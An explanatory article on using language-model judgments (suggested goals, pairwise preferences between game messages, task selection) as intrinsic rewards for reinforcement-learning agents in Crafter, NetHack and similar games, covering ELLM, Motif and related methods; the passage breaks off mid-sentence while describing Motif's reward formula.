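# Language-model judgments as intrinsic reward for agents in open-ended games

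## Why agents in open-ended games are given extra rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In a game, the reward usually comes from the game itself, as points or for finishing a task. Since 2023, several research groups have added another source. They ask a language model which goals in a game are worth pursuing, or which events are good for the player, and turn the answers into reward for a separate program that plays the game. Many games give reward so rarely that a program has almost nothing to learn from, and the added rewards are meant to address this older problem.

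The agent is the program that plays the game. At each step it receives an observation, such as a screen image or a line of text, and picks an action. Its policy assigns each action a probability based on what the agent has observed so far. An episode is one play-through, from the start to death, success or a time limit. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

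Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for opening a locked door and 0 for everything else, and the key is several rooms away. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) starts with much the same example, in which an agent that finds a key for the first time doesn't know that keys open doors, while a person knows this from common sense. Picking up the key earns 0, the same as walking into a wall. Until the agent happens to find the key, carry it to the door and use it, all within one episode, it has no evidence that any policy is better than another. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Distance makes the problem worse, because with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away is discounted to about a twentieth of its value.

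An agent that relies on luck can take a very long time to find a game's rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of keys, doors and traps, an agent that acts at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). Earlier that year, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested an agent in a nine-room maze. The agent started as far as possible from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. It did not reach the goal in any trial. With a second reward for seeing things it could not yet predict, the agent usually ended up reaching the goal every time.

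That extra reward is called an intrinsic reward. It does not come from the game, and it is meant to make the agent explore or learn useful skills. The task reward, also called the extrinsic reward, is what the game or the experimenter gives for the task itself. Most systems add the two as task reward + β × intrinsic reward, where β is a weight that someone has to choose.

### Paying for novelty

The oldest kind of intrinsic reward encourages an agent to visit states it has seldom visited. If n is the number of visits to a state, the bonus is 1/n or 1/√n, so on the fourth visit it is a quarter or a half, respectively, of what it was on the first. This works when there are few states and the agent returns to them. In a large game, nearly every screen differs in some detail from every earlier one, so nearly every count stays at 1 and the bonus is almost the same everywhere.

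Random network distillation (RND), from the 2018 paper of that name, avoids this problem by using two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns any observation x into a list of numbers f(x) that has no particular meaning. The predictor network trains on whatever the agent sees and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the predictor's squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². Networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the bonus is larger for unfamiliar screens. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues reported a mean score of 8,152 with the bonus, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without it and 4,753 for an average human. Without any task reward, the agent still found more than half the rooms. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists as one of RND's serious drawbacks that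 the bonus disappears once the predictor has learned well enough.

Many earlier methods gave the agent a bonus for failing to predict its next observation. These bonuses have a well-known weakness called the noisy-television problem. A screen of random static is always unpredictable, so the agent can earn more reward by watching it than by exploring. Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment by putting a television in their maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some very long runs eventually reached the goal reliably.

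RND was meant to be immune to noise, because the target's output depends only on the observation and so contains no randomness to predict. The evidence is mixed. In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), an RND agent still explored all of a small maze with added noise. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried a television that it could watch at any moment. RND gave its largest rewards for watching the television, and the agent did no better than one with no bonus. Even with a fixed target, the predictor keeps receiving unfamiliar inputs if the static keeps producing images unlike any before, which may explain why the two results differ.

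Solving the noisy-TV problem would still leave a larger one, which is that new experiences aren't necessarily useful. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, once the RND agent had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is likely because dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Novelty can also lead the agent to waste keys. The first level has four keys and six locked doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two of those doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and save its keys. A novelty reward instead favors opening the nearest door immediately, and the RND agent only rarely found the strategy of saving keys.

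Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) argue in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that most of the novelty an agent can discover in a large environment is irrelevant to the tasks it will face later. For example, the leaves on a tree never move the same way twice, but an agent learns nothing from watching them. The paper's system, ELLM, rewards the agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests.

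### Crafter and NetHack

Two games supply most of the evidence on language-model rewards, and their rules matter for reading the results.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a small two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft and built for research. Every episode takes place on a new map of 64 × 64 cells with forests, lakes, caves and ore. The agent sees only the cells near it and chooses among 17 actions. It must eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies and skeletons, and the episode ends when its health runs out or after 10,000 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it unlocks each of the 22 achievements, plus or minus 0.1 for every health point gained or lost. Many achievements require the agent to unlock several others first. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table,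 a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, and collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe made at the table.

Hafner's score for an agent is a kind of geometric mean of its success rates sᵢ, in per cent, on the 22 achievements: exp((1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1. The formula favours breadth. Going from never finding a diamond to finding one in 1% of episodes adds about thirteen times as much to the sum as going from 90% to 95% on collecting wood. Human experts scored 50.5%, and the best agent trained on the task reward scored 10.0%. An agent with only the RND novelty bonus scored 2.0%, barely more than the 1.6% for random play, even though the game has plenty to discover. The ag

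 scores are baselines from 2021, after a million steps of training, and should not be taken as current results.

NetHack is far bigger. It dates from 1987, and the player must go down through more than 50 dungeon levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor, and get out again to offer it to a god. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, packaged the game for reinforcement learning, with 93 actions and a dungeon that the program builds anew for each episode. An agent will almost never meet exactly the same situation twice, so plain visit counts are useless. A winning game can run to hundreds of thousands of steps, as *BALROG* (2024), a set of game tests for language models, notes. Researchers therefore mostly work on smaller tasks, and three of them recur in the literature on language-model rewards:

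- The score task pays the agent whatever the in-game score gains at each step, so reward comes fairly often.
- The staircase task pays for getting down to the next dungeon level. Klissarov and colleagues use versions that pay 50 on reaching the second, third or fourth level, and nothing before that.
- The oracle task pays for finding the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between levels 5 and 9. In the version of Klissarov and colleagues this too pays 50, once.

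By late 2024, *MaestroMotif* considered the original staircase task solved. The score task is harder to interpret because a higher score is some evidence of better play but not proof. Küttler and colleagues had warned that expert players can win NetHack while keeping their score low, and *MaestroMotif* notes that an agent can earn a very high score by staying on the early levels and killing weak monsters. For this reason, in September 2026, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* reported a separate measure of progress, taken from *BALROG*, alongside the score.

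On about 10 to 20% of screens, by Klissarov and colleagues' count, NetHack also prints a short message about what has just happened, for example that the player has killed a monster, is starving, or has bumped into a wall. These messages serve as ready-made captions, which are short texts that describe a state or an event.

### Novelty measured in words

In 2022 two groups used such captions to fix the novelty bonus. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that stands in the kitchen of a large house and has to make an omelette. A bonus for new states leads it to explore every room, when it would do better to stay in the kitchen and use the stove. A bonus for new descriptions of events favors using the stove, because "you light the stove" is more novel than a description of another corridor.

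One of their methods, L-NovelD, keeps an ordinary novelty bonus for places and adds one for messages. It runs RND on each message's text and rewards the rise in novelty from one message to the next, but only the first time a message appears in an episode. This requires an episodic count, a tally of how often each message has occurred in the current game, which later systems rely on heavily. The other method, L-AMIGo, uses a second network as a teacher that picks messages for the agent to bring about. The teacher earns reward when a goal takes the agent longer than a threshold number of steps, and loses reward when the goal takes less time or is impossible. The threshold rises as the agent improves. The teacher also receives the task reward whenever the agent earns it, which encourages goals that help with the task. In a task with a ball in a locked room and the key elsewhere, the teacher's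 goals progressed from "open the door" to picking up the key and finally to picking up the ball.

Across 13 tasks in two families of small games, one of them built from NetHack, L-AMIGo outperformed its version without language by 47%, and L-NovelD outperformed its own by 85%. Agents given a fixed reward for every message failed to learn, because many messages have no bearing on the task. In one task, which involves killing a minotaur with a magic wand, expert agents saw about 60 different messages and needed only 5 to 10 of them.

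*Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar method in realistic 3D scenes. It addresses the noisy television problem by rewarding new descriptions. A person would caption every frame of static "a TV with no signal", so a bonus for new captions stops at once. In a simulated house full of toys and furniture, agents learned 18 to 70% faster when the novelty bonus used image features from models trained on captioned pictures. In a simulated city with no task reward, the same change doubled the area the agent covered.

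In 2022 experiments, language helped mostly by sorting situations into sensible kinds, rather than through the meaning of the words. Mu and colleagues replaced each message with an arbitrary label, so that "go to the red door" became number 1 and "go to the blue door" number 2. L-NovelD did about as well with the labels as with the words, while L-AMIGo did 32% better with the words. When Tam and colleagues instead shuffled captions among the pictures, agents failed on the harder tasks. These results are consistent because arbitrary labels preserve the grouping of situations, so that all the ways of opening a red door still count as one event, whereas shuffled captions destroy it.

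Rewarding novelty in language did not rank kinds of events by their usefulness. In the minotaur task, the agent earned a bonus for seeing "That is a silly thing to zap", the game's reply to a blunder, until it had seen the message often enough. The L-AMIGo teacher could learn which goals were worth setting only from their difficulty and, once the agent had earned it, from the task reward. While learning, it set goals such as throwing stones at the minotaur, which does not work. Du and colleagues object that an agent seeking novelty in language could still spend its time trying every arrangement of the furniture in a house, because each has a new description.

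### Three uses of a judgment

From 2023 on, researchers used language models to supply the missing ranking. The model judges text about the game but does not play, and the systems differ in how they use its judgments. ELLM uses the model to suggest goals that make sense in the agent's present situation, then rewards the agent for reaching one. In the locked-door example, the model might suggest "pick up the key", and the agent would earn a reward for doing that long before it got near the door. Motif uses the model to choose the better of two game messages and trains a reward function on many such choices, so that a message about finding a key earns more reward than one about bumping into a wall. OMNI uses the model to select tasks from a list that are interesting enough to practise next. The model might select fetching keys and reject a tenth variation on walking across the room.

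ELLM and Motif use intrinsic rewards in the strict sense, because both add a term to the reward. OMNI adds no such term; the agent earns its reward by completing whatever task it faces, and the language model decides only which tasks come up. A bad suggestion in ELLM or a bad preference in Motif therefore rewards the agent for doing the wrong thing, and the agent will learn to do more of it, while a bad choice in OMNI wastes practice time on a dull task.

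## Rewarding goals that a language model suggests

ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models) splits training into two phases. In the first, called pretraining, Du and colleagues turn off the task reward and train the agent only on an intrinsic reward based on the judgments of a language model (the annotator). If the annotator never suggests a skill, the agent will learn it only by accident during this phase. In the second phase, the agent learns a particular task and can draw on what it learned in pretraining.

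### One step of the algorithm

The same cycle repeats at every step of the game:

1. A piece of code, the state captioner, turns the current screen into text. In Crafter it lists the kinds of objects in view, the items the agent carries, and any need that has run low, such as food.
2. The annotator receives this caption, a list of the verbs the agent can use, and the question "What do you do?" It replies with suggested goals such as "chop tree" or "drink water".
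3. The program deletes every goal that the agent has already achieved in this episode.
4. The agent acts.
5. A second captioner, the transition captioner, describes what the agent has just done.
6. SentenceBERT, a smaller language model, turns this caption and each remaining goal into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that come out alike for sentences with similar meanings. If the caption is close enough to one of the goals, the agent receives a reward.

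The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. Write c for the transition caption, g₁ to gₖ for the goals, and E for the embedding:

Δ(c, g) = E(c)·E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

reward = maxᵢ Δ(c, gᵢ) if this is above a threshold T, and 0 otherwise

For example, suppose the agent stands near a tree, a cow and a plant, and the annotator suggests "chop tree", "attack cow" and "eat plant". The agent attacked a cow earlier in the episode, so the program deletes that goal. The agent then cuts down the tree, and the captioner writes "You cut down a tree". Suppose this caption has a similarity of 0.80 with "chop tree" and 0.25 with "eat plant". If T is 0.5, the agent receives a reward of 0.80, because only the similarity with "chop tree" is above T. If it cuts down another tree in the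 same episode, it receives no reward, because "chop tree" is no longer on the list.

Du and colleagues used a threshold T of 0.5 with a captioner that had learned to write full sentences. Most of their Crafter runs used exact captions, which the program copied from the action itself, so the caption "chop tree" matched the goal "chop tree" perfectly. In those runs T was 0.99, which made the reward in effect 1 or 0.

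The method fails unless it deletes goals the agent has already achieved. When Du and colleagues let the agent earn reward for the same goal repeatedly, it learned a few easy goals and kept repeating them.

### Which goals are worth suggesting

Du and colleagues set three requirements for goals. The goals should be diverse, because a wide range is more likely to include something that resembles the later task. They should make sense, meaning that they are possible and that people care about them, so "chop tree" is better than "drink tree", and "drink water" is better than "walk into lava". They should also be feasible in the current context, so "chop tree" is a good goal only when a tree is in view. A language model could meet the first two requirements without knowing the state of the game, but it needs the caption to meet the third.

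In Crafter, the goals came from Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Of its suggestions, 64.9% were sensible and achievable. Another 13.6% didn't fit the situation, like making a table without wood, and 16.4% made no sense, like mining grass. The remaining 5% were things that Crafter doesn't allow, though most of these were reasonable ideas, such as building a house.

Some of this common sense came from the researchers' prompt, which included two worked examples with seven suggested goals between them. Those goals accounted for 6 of the 10 good actions for which the agent earned reward. Du and colleagues therefore tried a second prompt, with two example goals and a page of general instructions. The share of good suggestions fell to 34.1%, yet the agent explored about as well as before. One likely reason is that many bad suggestions are impossible to carry out. An agent can't build a house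 in Crafter, for example, so it never earns the reward for building one. But the agent could achieve other bad suggestions, and more than half of the goals that earned reward with the second prompt made no sense.

The second requirement also assumes that a language model's idea of a good goal is close to a person's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that the two differ in a setting where learners choose their own goals.

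A language model can supply goals in two ways. In the open-ended form, the model generates goals without a fixed list to choose from. In the yes/no form, a program lists every possible goal and queries the model about each one separately, accepting the goal if the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No". The yes/no form considers every goal, although it may reject a good one, and it works only if all the possible goals can be listed. Du and colleagues used open-ended prompting for Crafter and yes/no questions for a household simulator.

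Du and colleagues also varied what the agent could see. A goal-conditioned agent receives an embedding of the current suggestions along with its observation, while a goal-free agent sees only the game and must learn from experience what earns reward. Despite this extra information, the goal-conditioned agent had no significant advantage in Crafter's pretraining phase. Du and colleagues suspect that the goal-free agent could infer the goals from the situation. For example, when there is a tree in front of the agent, "chop tree" is probably one of the suggestions.

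### Pretraining in a modified Crafter

In Hafner's version of Crafter, the action "do" attacks a zombie, drinks water or collects wood from a tree, depending on what the agent is facing. Du and colleagues considered this too much help, because the agent did not have to choose a sensible verb. They replaced "do" with combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones, such as drinking a skeleton. They also made the agent's attacks stronger and reduced the wood needed for a table from two pieces to one. Undoing these two simplifications changed the results slightly but left the ranking of the methods the same.

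The comparison included several other sources of reward:

- RND is the prediction-error bonus described earlier.
- APT pays the agent for reaching states that are far from other states in its memory.
- Novelty pays for any verb and noun that the agent hasn't yet combined in this episode, provided it is facing the right object. Drinking a furnace counts.
- The oracle pays for every goal that is valid and feasible at the moment, using the game's own list. It shows roughly what perfect suggestions would achieve.

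Over five training runs with different random seeds, ELLM agents learned to unlock about 6 of the 22 achievements per episode. The oracle reached about 9, and APT, RND and Novelty all stayed below 3.

Novelty is the most informative of these baselines. Like ELLM, it rewards each goal once per episode, and it detects success exactly. It differs mainly in that nobody has removed the pointless goals, so the gap between its fewer than 3 achievements and ELLM's 6 is good evidence that the annotator's selection matters. However, the size of the gap is partly due to the new action set, which has 260 actions, most of them pointless. In the original game, the "do" action already filters out most pointless actions, so an annotator would have less to add. The oracle's 9 achievements also show that even with flawless suggestions, this learning algorithm fell far short of the full 22.

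### Seven tasks after pretraining

The agents then had to learn seven tasks: place a crafting table, attack a cow, make a wooden sword, mine stone, chop four trees in a row, collect water and then chop grass, and plant two plants in a row. Six of the tasks gave reward only on completion. For mining stone, Du and colleagues added rewards for the intermediate steps, because no pretraining method enabled agents to learn the task from a completion reward alone.

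Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the same network on the new reward, worked badly in Crafter for every method, including the oracle. Agents often lost useful habits early on, even one as basic as walking over to objects. The agents used DQN, an algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Reward came often during pretraining, but the new task gave almost none, so these estimates were far too high. Training lowered them for the actions that the agent usually took, and Du and colleagues think this is why it stopped taking them. Lower learning rates, rescaled rewards and frozen layers helped a little, but fine-tuning was still slower or worse than training from scratch.

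Guided exploration avoids the problem by training a new agent and keeping the pretrained one unchanged. A DQN agent normally explores by taking a random action some of the time. Here, the pretrained agent chose the action in half of those cases. The new network starts without inflated estimates, and the pretrained one can't forget anything because it no longer learns.

With this approach, ELLM was the only method that achieved some success on all seven tasks. Results varied a lot between tasks and between runs of the same task. Most ELLM agents had learned to place tables and attack cows during pretraining, so they had little trouble with those tasks. They had mostly not learned to make wooden swords, and progress there depended on when each agent happened to make one. The goal-conditioned version had the best average, but Du and colleagues gave it the sequence of subgoals for each task.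 The goal-free version did not get these subgoals, so its success on all seven tasks is clearer evidence for the value of pretraining.

### Tidying a house

The second test was Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot puts misplaced objects where people would keep them. Crowd workers had decided which places were right. Du and colleagues used four scenes, each with one room and five misplaced objects. The robot could only move forward, turn, look up or down, and pick up or put down an object, so reaching a single goal took many actions.

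This time the annotator was InstructGPT (text-davinci-002), which answered a yes/no question for each pair of object and place. The agent earned reward for picking up an object that was misplaced, according to the annotator, and for putting it in a place the annotator had approved.

The annotator recognised wrong places with 87.6% to 94.0% accuracy across the scenes. Its accuracy on right places was 85.7% and 87.5% in the first two scenes, but only 50% and 66.7% in the other two. Each object has few right places, so wrongly rejecting one can remove the only goal that would have led to success. Some of the annotator's disagreements with the crowd workers were not clearly mistakes. For example, it accepted a vase on the living-room table, which was not a right place according to the crowd workers' answers.

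ELLM had a higher success rate than the baselines during pretraining in three of the four scenes. Its success was much higher in the first two, where the annotator was also most accurate. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the annotator's errors limit what the agent learns. That is plausible, but there were only four scenes, and they also differed in objects and layout.

Fine-tuning worked better here than in Crafter. The pretraining and final rewards were nearly the same, since agents earned both for sensible placements, and performance dipped only slightly at the switch. The performance of goal-conditioned agents did drop at that point, because ELLM encodes all the current goals as one string, and when a single goal changes the agent has to relearn what the whole string means.

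### Captions, cost and the missing pickaxe

ELLM needs two captioners, which are easy to get in a game because the program already has data on what is on the screen. Elsewhere, someone has to train them. Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter with a transition captioner trained on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. Performance dropped but remained fairly good, even though the captioner often triggered rewards for things the agent hadn't done. This result comes from only three runs. The researchers concede that recording demonstrations or writing a reward function by hand could take less work in some settings.

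Queries also take time and money. At 0.02 seconds per query, a run of 5 million steps would have spent about 27 hours on queries and cost thousands of dollars at 2023 prices. Du and colleagues avoided most of this by storing the answers and reusing them. This helps in Crafter because the captions list kinds of objects without counting them, so many different screens produce the same question. Smaller and cheaper GPT-3 models gave worse results in early experiments, but later work has used smaller models. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to plan for a Crafter agent.

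The most serious problem was that Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs before it can collect stone, iron or diamonds. The omission left a large part of the game without guidance, because the agent got no reward for the step it most needed to learn. Such an omission can be worse than a foolish suggestion, which may do no harm if the agent can't carry it out.

Du and colleagues proposed four remedies: add a novelty reward such as RND, tell the annotator what the agent has achieved so far, put knowledge of the game into the prompt, or fine-tune the language model on the game. Later systems have used various forms of the first three.

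### Imagined play and goals written as code

Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024), in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, object that ELLM's guidance works only over short stretches. Their system, DLLM, has a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next. The agent practises on sequences that this network imagines, and it earns rewards for suggested goals inside them. In Crafter the annotator suggests five goals every ten steps. Within each imagined sequence, a goal k pays only once, at the first step where the predicted caption is similar enough to it:

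reward = α × wₖ × iₖ

Here wₖ is the cosine similarity, α is a fixed weight, and iₖ measures how unfamiliar the goal is. Liu and colleagues compute iₖ by applying RND to the goal's text. ELLM's rule against repetition resets each episode, so "chop tree" can earn reward at the start of every game throughout training. In DLLM its value falls as training goes on. The RND predictor trains on the goals that the annotator has suggested, whether or not the agent has reached them, so a difficult goal that is suggested often could lose its value before the agent ever achieves it.

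After a million steps in Crafter, DLLM with GPT-4 scored 26.4%, compared with 14.5% for DreamerV3, a strong world-model agent without a language model. After 5 million steps, DLLM scored 38.1% with GPT-4 and 37.6% with GPT-3.5, so the stronger language model made little difference by then. GPT-4 had suggested more goals that were new to the agent, but also more that were infeasible at the time. As with ELLM's second prompt, the share of sound suggestions poorly predicted how well the agent did.

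Liu and colleagues also ran ELLM. In Minecraft, where the agent earns one point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, ELLM averaged 0.3 points, DreamerV3 9.1 and DLLM 10.0. DLLM learns from the task reward as well as from the suggestions, and it has a world model, which ELLM lacks. Comparing DLLM with DreamerV3 therefore gives a better measure of the value of the suggestions, and in Minecraft DLLM scored less than one point higher.

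In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) aim to query the language model less often. In their system, SGRL, a language model writes a program that chooses goals. The program reads a text description of the state and returns the top three goals with weights. Every 2 million steps, the language model revises the weights according to what the agent has unlocked. The researchers explicitly request a tool-crafting tree in the prompt, so they supply some of the knowledge that Codex lacked when it left out the pickaxe.

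SGRL uses its goals differently from ELLM. The goals become part of the agent's input, and a second language model selects the actions that fit each goal. A mask blocks most of the other actions, and it loosens and tightens during training. Qi and colleagues describe no added reward for reaching a goal.

They compared SGRL with ELLM, with PPO (a standard learning algorithm that uses no language model) and with AdaRefiner, a system that revises the annotator's prompt using feedback from the agent. They tested all four in Craftax-Classic, a faster copy of Crafter, and averaged the scores over five runs of 5 million steps each. The last column is calculated from the reported speeds.

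| Method | Score | Steps per second | Time for 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRL | 33.8% | 1,850 | 45 minutes |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5% | 30 | 46 hours |
| ELLM | 28.4% | 90 | 15 hours |
| PPO | 24.8% | 13,530 | 6 minutes |

ELLM's lead over PPO is 3.6 points, while PPO's results had a spread of 5.7. PPO could have taken 150 times as many steps in the time ELLM needed for its 5 million. Where game steps run this fast, that is a strong argument against querying a language model during play. However, Qi and colleagues departed from ELLM's design by querying its annotator (here DeepSeek-V3) only every 200 steps to save time and money, and many suggestions would have been out of date by the next query. Querying more often would have made ELLM even slower.

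Comparisons of SGRL's variants suggest that an agent benefits from the annotator's guidance but should not be held to it strictly throughout training. After 10 million steps, the full system scored 43.9%. With a strict mask that never loosened, the agent started well but ended at 38.5%, below the 40.0% it reached with no mask. Removing the weights on the goals lowered the score most, to 35.3%.

In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) go further by leaving the reward unchanged and putting the language model's advice into the agent's observation, so the agent can learn when to follow it. Bad advice can still waste the agent's time, but the agent gets no reward for following it. Jain and Grossmann tested the method on three sets of small grid-world tasks from BabyAI. The benefit grew with difficulty, and on the hardest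 tasks the final success rate was 71% higher than the baseline's in relative terms.

### Goals matched to the agent's competence

ELLM's annotator suggests goals based on what is on the screen. Apart from the removal of goals already achieved in the episode, its suggestions don't depend on the agent's ability, so it may keep suggesting a goal that the agent mastered long ago or one that is far too hard. An older line of research chooses goals by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a goal. The agent makes no progress on goals that it has mastered or that are far too hard, so it spends its time on the goals in between.

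Progress is hard to measure when there are thousands of goals. Testing the agent on each one takes too long, and relying on the attempts it happens to make leaves most goals with hardly any data. Researchers have often sorted goals into groups by hand, which requires knowing in advance which goals are alike.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, train a language model to predict the agent's chance of success on any goal from the goal's text and the starting scene. After each episode the predictor learns from the result. Similar goals have similar embeddings, so one success at growing a plant also raises the estimates for other plants. The system keeps older copies of the predictor and compares them with the current one:

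progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

As a hypothetical example, if the estimate for a goal has risen from 0.30 to 0.55, its progress is 0.25. An impossible goal that stays at 0.01 has a progress of 0. The formula uses the absolute value so that goals the agent is forgetting also get more practice. The system picks goals in proportion to their progress, with some random choices.

Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game about picking up objects, growing plants and feeding animals. The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something required. About 25 goals (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind of goal. Training lasted 500,000 episodes, or only 20 per goal if spread evenly.

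Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made groups of goals to reach a 90% success rate in every goal category. A method with such groups learned faster, largely because its designers had put all the impossible goals into one group that it could easily skip. On goals it had never seen, MAGELLAN's predictions of success were off by 0.11 on average, close to the 0.09 of the method with groups, but its error on goals involving carnivores was 0.30.

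These results come from a small, well-structured environment, and Gaven and colleagues advise against extending them to real-world learning. MAGELLAN also needs a ready-made list of goals and an exact test of success for each. It covers the wooden pickaxe if that goal is on the list, but can't add it otherwise. ELLM's annotator proposes goals without information about the agent's abilities, while MAGELLAN tracks those abilities but doesn't propose goals.

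Outside games, *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a language-model agent that files the skills it has acquired in a tree, sorted by category. A planner scores possible new tasks partly by how many skills each category holds and how often the agent has used them. Every task list must span at least four categories, so that the agent doesn't keep practising one kind of work. The scores affect only what the agent tries next, and the agent earns no reward for them.

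## Turning preferences between game messages into a reward

ELLM's agent got no guidance on making a wooden pickaxe because its annotator never named that goal. Motif, Klissarov and colleagues' NetHack system, doesn't need named goals because it learns its reward from which of two game messages its own annotator prefers, over many such pairs.

First, the annotator compares messages. A small network then learns from those comparisons to score each message. Finally, after the annotator has finished all its comparisons, the agent starts training in the game with a reward based on the scores.

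### Half a million comparisons

The messages come from games that other agents played. Klissarov and colleagues trained ten copies of a standard NetHack agent to maximise the in-game score, each for a billion steps, and recorded 100 episodes from each copy after every 100 million steps. The roughly 10 million observations therefore cover players of varying skill. They include no actions or rewards, so recordings of people playing could in principle be used instead.

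Klissarov and colleagues drew 500,000 random pairs from these observations. The annotator was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The researchers first asked it about NetHack, and it accurately described the game and its goal. Another language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, wrongly described NetHack as "a first-person shooter video game".

A system prompt gives the annotator the role of a helpful and honest judge of progress in NetHack. This wording helped it keep to the messages in front of it, whereas some other prompts led it to make up events. For each pair, the main prompt then instructs the annotator to:

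1. write down what it knows about NetHack, including the goal of the game;
2. prefer players who raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs;
3. analyse each message, using only its text and knowledge of the game;
4. compare the two;
5. answer "1", "2" or "None" in a fixed format.

A program searches the model's reply for the answer. If it finds none, it prompts the model once more, and if the second reply has no answer either, it drops the pair. With most prompts, about 90% of queries produced a usable answer. In 5 to 10% of pairs the two messages were identical, often because both were empty, and the program recorded "neither" without querying the model.

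Item 2 affects how to interpret the results, because it partly determines what the annotator counts as good play. The researchers could replace this single sentence with one that favours gold, descent or combat, or leave it out. They also tested a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning, and the new wording made a large difference on the oracle task.

Klissarov and colleagues published two of the annotator's answers in full. In one, the annotator compared "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." and chose the first. Its reasons were that a staircase suggests a way deeper into the dungeon and that the helm could help in combat, while solid stone offers neither. The choice is sensible, but part of the reasoning is wrong, because a "staircase up" in NetHack leads back towards the surface.

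The other pair consisted of an empty message and "It's solid stone.", which appears when the player bumps into a wall. The annotator misread this too, as meaning that the player was standing on a stone floor. It still correctly concluded that neither message showed any progress, and answered "None". It added that the player's surroundings, inventory and dungeon level would help more in judging progress, but Motif's prompt contains none of these. Neither misreading did any harm, because the next phase uses only the final choice.

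Annotating the pairs takes a fair amount of computing, but it is done only once. On their code page, Klissarov and colleagues estimate about 72 GPU-hours per 100,000 pairs on their hardware, or about 360 for the full set, and they expect 100,000 pairs to be enough to roughly reproduce most of their results. The agent then trains for 2 billion steps, so querying the annotator at every step, as ELLM does when it has no stored answer, could take up to 4,000 times as many queries as annotating the full set.

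### From answers to numbers

The network that learns from these answers is a small convolutional network. It reads a message character by character and outputs one number, r. For two messages A and B, the difference between their numbers determines how likely the annotator is to prefer A:

P(A ≻ B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. Suppose the network gives "You find a hidden door." a value of 1.8 and "You see here a tin." a value of 0.3. Then P = 6.05 / (6.05 + 1.35), or about 0.82, so the network predicts that the annotator would choose the first message about four times out of five.

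Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the annotator's actual answer. The loss for one pair is:

- −ln P(A ≻ B) if the annotator chose A;
- −ln P(B ≻ A) if it chose B;
- −½ ln P(A ≻ B) − ½ ln P(B ≻ A) if it chose neither.

In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the hidden door and 1.70 if it chose the tin. An answer of "neither" counts as half a vote for each message, so the loss is the average of the two, 0.95. That loss would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if both messages had the same value, so training on "neither" pulls the two values together. Klissarov and colleagues also allow "neither" because an annotator that always had to choose would guess when unsure, and the guesses would add noise.

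The gap between two messages' values reflects how consistently the annotator prefers one message to the other. It doesn't directly measure how much better one event is. If the annotator always chose a small advantage over no advantage, training would push the two values far apart.

The trained network gives some of its highest scores to "The door opens.", "You descend the stairs.", "You find a hidden passage." and "You kill the newt!" Messages about kicking the player's kitten, collapsing under a heavy load and attacking a harmless character score near the bottom. Most of these scores match good play, but "It's a wall." also scores near the top. Klissarov and colleagues noticed that the annotator tends to prefer longer messages, which may make the reward worse but can't explain the high score for such a short message.

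### What a repeated message pays

The loss depends only on differences, so adding 10 to every message's value would change nothing in this phase. It would change a great deal for an agent that collects those values as reward. Klissarov and colleagues therefore standardise the values by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. They then compute the intrinsic reward for a message m as

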